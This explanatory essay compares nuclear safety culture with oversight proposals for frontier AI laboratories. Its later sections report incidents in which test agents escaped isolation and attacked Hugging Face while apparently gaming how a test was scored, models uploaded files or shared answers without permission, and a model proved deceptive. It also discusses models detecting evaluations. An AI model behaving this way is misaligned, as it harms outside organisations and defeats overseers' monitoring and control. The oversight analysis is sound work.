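# Nuclear safety culture as a model for frontier AI laboratories

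## What is nuclear safety culture, and has it made reactors safer?

Nuclear safety culture is the shared attitudes and practices through which organisations that run, build or regulate reactors give safety the attention it warrants, ahead of output. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Regulators now write it into their policies, inspectors look for signs of it, and operators survey their staff about it. Some engineers and scholars urge the companies that develop the most capable AI to copy it.

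### Three accidents' worth of meaning

The idea of safety culture is older than the term. On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators, who had no instrument to measure the water level in the reactor, cut off the emergency cooling water, and about a third of the fuel melted. According to *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a presidential commission found badly trained operators, confusing procedures and an industry that had failed to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. Investigators for the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote that the main deficiencies "are not hardware problems, they are management problems" (quoted in Morrow, Koves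 and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*).

Seven years later, a night crew at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran an overdue electrical test at a power level where their reactor was unstable, and the reactor exploded. INSAG's first report, in September 1986, concluded that good formal procedures were insufficient without a "nuclear safety culture." Soviet officials were blaming the operators at the time. After later Soviet studies, INSAG's updated report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1993), known as INSAG-7, shifted its emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. The rods had graphite tips, so the power rose when an operator pressed the shutdown button. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, designers had warned the plant's managers about the rods three years before the accident, and nobody had answered.

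INSAG kept the word "culture" in its update but used it to criticize whole organizations, not as a polite way of blaming the staff. *Much ado about safety culture*, a 2006 article, quotes the update as finding a deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations".

### Who has to do what

The term had no agreed meaning for five years, until INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics of an organisation and the attitudes of its staff that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant come before everything else and get "the attention warranted by their significance".

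The group then divided responsibility for safety among governments, companies and managers. Governments must give regulators enough money, staff and legal power, and protect them from interference. A company's board must declare that safety overrides production, and must set up an internal unit that scrutinises the plant and reports to senior management. Managers have the harder job of applying this policy day to day. They define who is responsible for what, train people to understand the consequences of mistakes, and avoid bonuses that depend on output alone. They treat errors mainly as something to learn from. They may discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but never in a way that encourages others to hide mistakes.

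INSAG demanded that individuals have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. A worker with a questioning attitude asks before starting a task whether she understands it, what could go wrong, and what she would do if it did. A rigorous and prudent approach means following the procedure, avoiding shortcuts, and stopping to think when something unexpected happens. Communication covers documenting results, including routine ones, and getting useful information from other people. Questioning is in some tension with following procedures, which INSAG addresses mostly through timing. Workers should raise doubts before the work begins, follow the procedure while it fits, and stop when it no longer does.

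INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it listed things an outsider could check, such as how long safety systems stay out of service, how many repair orders are waiting, and whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available.

The IAEA's later report *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15, 2002) turned these checks into harder questions. One is whether senior managers visibly back someone who has stopped work for a good reason, since staff who have doubts should assume that the worst could happen and stop. Another is whether staff report near misses, which are events that did no serious harm but could have. Near misses outnumber real events by at least ten to one, so a plant that logs few of them relative to its accidents probably has a reporting problem rather than a safe workforce.

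A table in the same report lists five stages in a plant's decline: overconfidence, complacency, denial, danger and collapse. Overconfidence grows out of good past results and praise from independent evaluators, so a plant's clean record is ambiguous evidence about its safety culture. INSAG warned that managers need to catch the decline in the first two stages, or at the latest early in the third, when minor events are multiplying but people still call them isolated.

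### One near miss, from the valve to the other plants

Attitudes toward safety fade without procedures to sustain them. Suppose a relief valve sticks open during a routine test, and a technician notices and closes it by hand. In a healthy reporting culture, she files a report even though nothing leaked and the test finished on time.

Her report enters the plant's corrective action programme, the system in which staff log every problem, grade it, find its cause and track the fix. A trivial problem may need only a repair. A stuck valve that could drain coolant warrants a root cause investigation into why it stuck and why maintenance missed it. Someone takes responsibility for the fix, and the entry stays open until the work is done. The technician then hears what came of her report, a step INSAG emphasised because people stop reporting problems when they hear nothing back.

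Other plants then have to learn the lesson. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US operators have inspected one another since 1979, collects event data from its members. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, explained that INPO writes reports on single events or on patterns across the industry, with recommendations for other stations. Software now tags incoming events by keyword so that INPO can spot trends. NRC inspectors assess whether each plant's corrective action programme works and whether the plant uses experience from elsewhere.

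The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that if a shared database of incidents had existed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the operators might have known about earlier failures of the valve involved and closed it.

Reporting is the weakest link in the chain. Workers who expect punishment for themselves or a colleague will not file reports, and later analysis cannot make up for what they leave out. Regulators can also discourage reporting. The number of recorded failures rises when reporting improves, and the IAEA report warns that a regulator who overreacts to the rise may stifle the improvement. INSAG wanted a system that staff regard as just, but not one free of blame. Deliberate violations would still have consequences, and failing to speak up would be unacceptable.

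### Hostages, insurers and inspectors

INPO has about 300 staff and some 60 people on loan from the industry. Its teams visit plants, compare what they see with the industry's standards of excellence, and record each serious gap as an "area for improvement" that the station must close. Utilities pay for this, and their chief executives sit on INPO's board, which could encourage leniency. But Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told Camacho (2026), for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

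Companies submit to INPO because the public does not distinguish much between operators, so an accident at the worst plant threatens the business of the best. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The Fukushima accident in Japan hurt operators abroad in this way when it halted the nuclear revival many had expected in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors.

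Reactor owners also have financial incentives to keep plants safe. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. This gives chief executives a financial reason to care when safety slips at a competitor's plant.

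Governments also oversee plants. In the US, the NRC permanently stations resident inspectors at each plant, and they can go where they like. The IAEA sends teams of foreign specialists to review a plant when its government invites them, but it cannot compel anyone to act on the findings. The NRC has mostly relied on persuasion to promote safety culture. It issued its first policy statements on the subject in 1989, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the agency's 2011 statement praised a positive safety culture without requiring one.

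### The record

The United States has had no reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. INPO's own indicators also look good. Place told Gallier that INPO had just under 70 per cent of stations in the category it monitors least, and that every year since 2020 the industry had beaten its target for reducing precursor events. Camacho describes 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the US fleet and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

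None of this shows that safety culture made reactors safer. It would help to know whether plants with better cultures perform better, and Morrow and colleagues tried to find out. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owns the survey data. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to answer questions about their plant. They received usable answers from 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97 per cent of the country's operating sites. Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores for each site and compared them with eleven measures of performance in the same year and the next.

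The table gives the correlations for six of those measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that a higher culture score always goes with proportionally less of the problem. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
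| Rate of events from human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall culture score was significantly related to six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, always in the expected direction. This pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The significant relations were moderate, however, with culture scores accounting for roughly 7 to 21 per cent of the variation between sites.

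Where staff saw less of a questioning attitude, more people took their concerns to the regulator in both years (−0.41 and −0.48), as one would expect if workers go to the regulator when managers don't listen. Statements about personal responsibility predicted very little, because almost everyone agreed with them. Any attempt to measure culture by asking people whether they care about safety will have the same problem.

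The result is tentative. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so a shutdown that spring could have made people's answers more negative, in which case performance would have affected the culture score rather than the reverse. Perceived training quality had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 with shutdowns a year later, which is consistent with that explanation but could also be noise. Several of the eleven measures also consist of inspectors' judgements about matters close to culture, so some of the agreement may come from measuring the same thing twice. Morrow and colleagues wrote that a single survey cannot establish cause, and that they did not know whether the findings would apply to other industries.

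British evidence supports the same conclusion and has a similar weakness. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes a survey with 3,480 responses from 15 nuclear organisations. Organisations that government inspectors rated highly on safety also scored higher on culture, but an inspector's rating is an opinion and may rest partly on the impression a workplace makes.

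The record also includes failures such as Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in February 2002 that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel, even though the plant belonged to INPO and had NRC inspectors on site. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, the owner had replaced the head and finished the other repairs by late 2003, but the NRC still refused a restart because the company had not done enough to restore its safety culture. The NRC was therefore willing to keep a repaired reactor shut over safety culture, but only after the damage had occurred.

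The NRC tightened its oversight of safety culture in 2006. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), a staff review of fifteen years of results, reported that the system worked very well at diagnosing plants whose performance had already fallen badly. At plants with early symptoms, inspectors could often see the weakness but sometimes struggled to get the owner to act. This is a serious limitation because INSAG thought intervention mattered most in the early stages.

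When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, the vocabulary of safety culture was 25 years old, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, had existed for about two decades. A tsunami about 15 metres high had overtopped the plant's 5.1-metre seawall and flooded its emergency power supply. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had repeatedly ignored estimates, some from its own experts, that the wall was too low. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) also named the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor. Japan had no independent regulator, because its ministry of economy both promoted and regulated nuclear power,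 and neither the vocabulary nor the peer network made up for that.

Using culture to explain both failures and successes risks circularity, because investigators who look for a weak culture after an accident will usually find one. Isolating culture's effect in advance is also difficult. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure, so researchers rely on proxies such as unplanned shutdowns. After 1979, American operators also got a stronger regulator, better training and new emergency plans at about the same time as INPO, and since every utility joined INPO, there is no comparison group. Operators also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. An earlier review for the NRC found that evidence linking culture to operational safety was easier to obtain for chemical plants than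 for nuclear ones. Culture probably improves safety, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### Too careful?

Since 2025 the industry has been arguing about whether it has taken safety culture too far. In the United States the newcomers are reactor start-ups, many with founders from Silicon Valley. The White House wanted new reactors in a Department of Energy pilot programme to sustain fission by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that, as of April, only one of the nine companies taking part, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early for us to fully commit", since INPO's model was developed around large plants and the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small ones. A third, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said few had joined because businesses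 question any structure that does not add directly to profit, and newcomers have not yet seen INPO's benefits.

INPO replies with the hostage argument again, that an accident at a start-up would hurt everyone. It adds that it is already working with most of the leading developers and is willing to adapt. The objection about size is reasonable, but it bears more on how INPO should inspect a small reactor than on whether anyone should inspect it. That second question is more pressing because the NRC, on White House instructions, is moving resources from oversight to licensing. Nieh has defended a plan for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. That may be true of the existing fleet, but it is a weaker argument for companies outside INPO, which helped to build that culture.

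A second dispute concerns radiation doses. Operators have long had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which means below the legal limit where practical. Presidential orders in May 2025 called for a reassessment of that principle, and in July a report from Idaho National Laboratory proposed higher dose limits. The review was still under way in January 2026, when Place told Gallier that INPO stays out of such policy and that plants have no trouble meeting the existing limits. He accepted that the right level of control is open to debate, but doubted that the United States would move far from other countries, because vendors want to sell their designs abroad.

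In Britain, after an official review of nuclear regulation in 2025, the Chancellor, the finance minister, wrote to regulators and industry leaders asking what they were doing about "excessive risk aversion", proceduralism and a reluctance to challenge established ways of working. The Office for Nuclear Regulation announced a joint reply on 12 November in *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026). The regulator and a new forum of chief executives largely agreed with the criticism, warned of an energy security gap unless there was urgent reform, and promised to remove duplicated safety processes without compromising standards.

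Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's deregulation drive rests on assumption and plays down safety risks. In its annual report in October, the regulator found the sector safe and secure, but it also recorded industrial safety shortfalls at Sellafield and kept the Hartlepool power station under significantly enhanced attention, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

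Both sides can cite the IAEA's 1991 INSAG report. It advised regulators to avoid needlessly prescriptive rules and not to stifle innovation by insisting on old methods, and a reluctance to challenge established practice is close to the opposite of a questioning attitude. But the same passage also asked regulators to stay formally separate from the companies they oversee, and by that standard the joint letter looks worse than the reforms it describes. A former chief nuclear inspector told Pashby (2026, *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor*) that he did not believe a regulator could have "a shared purpose with the industry that it is regulating".

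## What do its advocates want AI laboratories to adopt?

People who want AI laboratories to learn from nuclear power propose different changes. Some want staff and managers to behave differently. Others want the companies to form a body that inspects its own members, as US reactor operators did with INPO, and others want a government regulator that can refuse permission. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a regulator can license a company whose employees are afraid to speak up.

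Press coverage often blurs the difference between regulating AI laboratories like nuclear plants and having them adopt nuclear safety practices themselves. When David Robinson left OpenAI and called for nuclear-style safeguards in October 2026, Engadget titled its report *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026). But the report quoted Robinson on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which a company could adopt without any regulator.

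### Sprinting from launch to launch

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on its safety team. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. OpenAI had written rules, including some he had helped write, and his complaint was mostly about how people worked.

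In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported his argument that failures are inevitable under that approach and that the stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. He pointed to incidents since the start of the summer in which AI agents had escaped their controlled spaces and attacked outside targets. He thought such mistakes were typical, given "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

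He proposed that AI laboratories operate as aviation and nuclear power do, with enough backup and planning that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Backup systems are a matter of engineering. A reactor needs them however conscientious its staff are, and a laboratory that tests agents capable of breaking into other people's computers would need them too. Planning is closer to what INSAG meant by culture, because it depends on whether managers will accept a delay. Beyond backup and planning, Robinson called alignment (training AI to respect human values) essential and said that the industry had failed even to define it.

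OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Most of these measures are technical controls, so they address Robinson's point about backup better than his point about haste.

### An INPO for AI

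Akhil Bhardwaj argues for self-regulation in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science. He calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another", much as Joseph Rees described the members of INPO. He asks whether they can act on their own before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and he offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint. He considers government rules essential but thinks what companies can do themselves is the more immediate question. He cites a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or cause mass misdiagnosis.

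Bhardwaj describes the same shared danger to reputation as Rees, but he also describes companies that feel compelled to follow a reckless competitor, or that take its release of a dangerous model as permission to do the same. Competition therefore pushes companies to copy the worst performer. A peer body would have to make them fear shared disgrace more than falling behind.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied the precedents more systematically. They used regulatory documents, incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' expertise and resources.

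Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, and a consortium attached to the US government's AI Safety Institute. They address another two to national regulators, so they, like Bhardwaj, treat self-regulation as an addition to state regulation. INPO has also always operated alongside a regulator that can keep a plant shut.

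### Permission from the state

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024).

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical software, argued in 2023 that laboratories invoke nuclear-scale risk yet resist nuclear-style rules. Even readers who doubt that the risk is so large can accept her charge of inconsistency. It gained some support in the autumn of 2026, when executives said after a White House meeting that they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts rather than government rules, according to Japan Today. But President Trump vehemently opposed such rules, so the executives were not rejecting rules he had offered.

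Some members of Congress want to create an AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would place a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR comes closest to nuclear practice because developers would need approval before releasing a model. The choice of department deserves some suspicion because Commerce also promotes American business, a conflict of roles like the one in Japan's economy ministry before Fukushima.

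*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous policy document from November, proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies. Government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

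A team of examiners would then work at each company developing the most advanced models, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during a model's development. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, the document also proposes independent testing before deployment, as for a new weapon.

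The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or "business decisions". This limit probably makes the plan easier to pass, but it could keep examiners away from much of what INSAG meant by safety culture. Whether to delay a launch because an engineer has doubts is a business decision, and so is whether to pay managers according to how much they ship.

### Who may stop the work

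INSAG wanted workers to stop when they were unsure, and managers to visibly support those who had good reason to stop. The equivalent in a laboratory would be to let anyone pause a training run or test they were working on. For example, an engineer might notice that the software monitoring a group of agents has stopped recording, or that a half-trained model is already far better at hacking than the safety plan assumed. Because the plan no longer matched the facts, she could pause the work without proving that anything dangerous was happening. Whoever wanted to resume would have to explain why it was safe.

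The losses from a false alarm would usually be bearable. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one, so they would mainly lose computing time and some of their lead over competitors.

Releases allow more time for thought, so a safety unit could have the power to stop one. The unit would report to the chief executive or the board, not to the people responsible for the launch. An unfinished test, an unresolved finding or doubt about the tests themselves would be sufficient grounds. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them and might behave differently once in use. Reviewers therefore need to bring a questioning attitude to good results too, and ask what else could explain a pass.

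None of these measures will work if stopping work over a safety concern damages an employee's career. INSAG advised nuclear plants against bonuses based only on output. By the same reasoning, a laboratory would not base pay and promotion only on launches.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends that outside evaluators working inside companies also have clear ways to escalate concerns. Escalation takes a concern to someone with more authority, who may still decide to carry on. The bills in Congress go further and would give the government the power to block a model. The *Safety and Security Framework* calls for examiners to address risks before they become threats, but it does not specify whether they could halt a training run.

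### What counts as a near miss

The *Safety and Security Framework* cites "a string of near misses" at AI companies without defining the term. INSAG's meaning applies fairly easily to AI. It covers an agent's attempt to leave its test environment that a working barrier stops, a night when monitoring was off but nothing happened, and a release that caused no harm even though it went ahead before a required test was finished. The attacks on outside targets that Robinson described go beyond near misses.

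In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted outside evaluators to examine AI systems, the companies' practices and "any significant incidents of real-world harm". If laboratories reported only incidents that met that threshold, they would leave out the events that give nuclear plants most of their early warnings. Evaluators with access to a company's operational practices could still ask to see its log of smaller problems, if it keeps one.

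A report would go first to a team that runs a corrective action programme like a nuclear plant's and does not answer to the people responsible for the launch. An industry body would then pass the lesson to other laboratories, because a flaw that let an agent escape one company's test environment may exist in another's. Companies have reason to hesitate to share this information, since a candid report could reveal what an unreleased model can do or show an attacker how to repeat the escape.

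Protecting people who report problems requires distinguishing mistakes from deliberate violations, as INSAG did. A researcher who forgot to switch the monitoring back on should be able to report it without risking her job, but one who switched it off to save time should expect consequences. So should a manager who retaliates against either for reporting. The *Safety and Security Framework* credits whistleblowers with revealing the risks companies take, but includes no protections for them.

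The document requires defence contractors to disclose known risks and significant incidents to the government, and makes companies civilly liable if they knowingly conceal serious risks. Such penalties are reasonable, but they could discourage record-keeping, since a company that never writes a problem down is harder to hold liable for hiding it. The document reduces this problem by also penalising reckless disregard of warning signs, but directly requiring companies to keep a log would reduce it further.

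### Who inspects, and who reads the findings

By September 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories had themselves called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Since then, the debate has mostly been about the terms of that arrangement. GovAI explains that outsiders want this access because third-party tests have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, whereas much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally.

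Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one at a time. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

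| Proposal | Who inspects | Access or scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Several organisations with no other significant business with the company | AI systems, significant incidents and company practices | Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms |
| GovAI | Independent evaluators, continuously | Internal systems, staff and documents | Detailed reports at least quarterly |
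| Apollo Research | Independent evaluators | Evidence for and against the developer's safety claims | Public reports |
| *Safety and Security Framework* | Federal examiners | Facilities and models | Not addressed |

The proposals for private evaluators would make more information public than INPO does, since INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. Confidentiality may make a plant's staff more candid, but INPO's members also face a regulator that publishes its own inspection reports. AI companies have no such regulator. Until they do, publication is the main way for anyone outside a laboratory to learn that an evaluator found a problem and the company ignored it. The federal examiner plan leaves open whether examiners would publish their findings. It is modeled on both bank examiners, who keep their findings confidential, and the NRC, which publishes most of its own.

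GovAI wants assessments to cover at least the alignment of a company's models, the monitoring of AI agents it uses internally, and the security controls and permissions on those agents. Culture is not on this minimum list, so an evaluator could cover every item and still learn little about it, although access to staff would let evaluators ask.

The idea of assessing safety culture directly is a few years old. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposed that developers should have to show a regulator that their risks stay below set thresholds, and it included safety culture in the evidence they could offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that people outside the leading companies cannot reliably check what those companies claim about safety and security. A claim to have a strong safety culture is among the hardest to judge, because a company can make it without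 having done anything to support it.

INSAG looked for evidence of safety culture that an outsider could check, and most of it has an equivalent in AI laboratories. An auditor could find out how long monitoring systems stay out of service, how many safety findings were still open at the last launch, and whether teams follow the test procedure when a quicker one is available. Staff surveys would help if they asked about events rather than a sense of personal responsibility, which nearly everyone claims to have. An auditor would probably learn more by asking employees whether they have ever seen someone delay a launch over a safety concern, and what happened to that person afterwards.

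## How much of this do AI laboratories already do?

By late 2026 OpenAI had repeatedly stopped work over safety. Laboratories were weaker at reporting problems, and they admitted outside inspectors on terms they had agreed to. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which had the year's best-known accident and has published a good deal about it. Much less is known about how its competitors behave when something goes wrong.

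### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

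There had been earlier signs. In September OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, the first from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October and again in January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another case, which the article does not date, models in training exchanged answers through an internal system. The dates show when the incidents happened, not when OpenAI discovered them, so it is unclear what staff knew before July. A nuclear plant that had noticed such events would have had to log them in its corrective action programme, and inspectors would later have asked what it did about them. California is raising a similar question in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November, which alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

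OpenAI did not catch the intrusion as it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cited The Verge. One reason may be that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools, a gap OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The NRC's long-standing rules require US reactor operators to notify the regulator of a significant event within one to eight hours, depending on its severity, and to file a written report within 60 days, but such deadlines do little good if nobody has noticed the event.

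OpenAI then investigated itself and invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three visitors spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would cover and could redact anything that was not already public. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also praised the company for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

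METR's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned fixes. METR could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why the company had let it happen. The NRC would examine both a failure at a plant and the management behind it, as it did after Three Mile Island. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its findings, but it had needed an invitation, which NRC inspectors do not. METR has since called for investigators to have access to complete records and to staff for interviews, according to The Decoder.

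Other companies could learn about the attack from OpenAI's report, its talk at the Black Hat security conference and METR's findings. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reviewed its agents' past activity and notified organisations they had affected. This disclosure was in one respect more open than INPO's evaluations, which are confidential. But AI has no equivalent of INPO, which turns events into recommendations and sends teams to visit its members. Other laboratories needed the lesson too, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

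### Two pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted them case by case. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

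OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and the company kept this written promise at some disadvantage to itself. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had rolled back its own commitment to pause in February, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

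The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause is closer to nuclear practice than the August one, because a failed barrier was enough to stop the work.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve the first model suggests that OpenAI cared about more than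 its launch schedule.

The August rules resemble INSAG's advice to stop when unsure. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

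By November, OpenAI could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. OpenAI also reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release.

The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it had called them an aspiration and conceded that matching nuclear power's rigour would be hard.

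These rules mostly concern alarms and orders, whereas INSAG wanted an ordinary worker's doubts to be enough to stop a job. The closest example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It suspended access, built new tests and restored limited access. This shows that the company was willing to act on unexpected results, but not whether one engineer could have stopped the work alone.

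### Who has to be told, and how soon

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI added a voluntary disclosure policy in September.

| Rule | What it covers | Usual deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | California |
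| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York |
| OpenAI's policy | Misbehaviour by its models | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
| NRC rules | Significant events at a reactor | 1 to 8 hours | The regulator |

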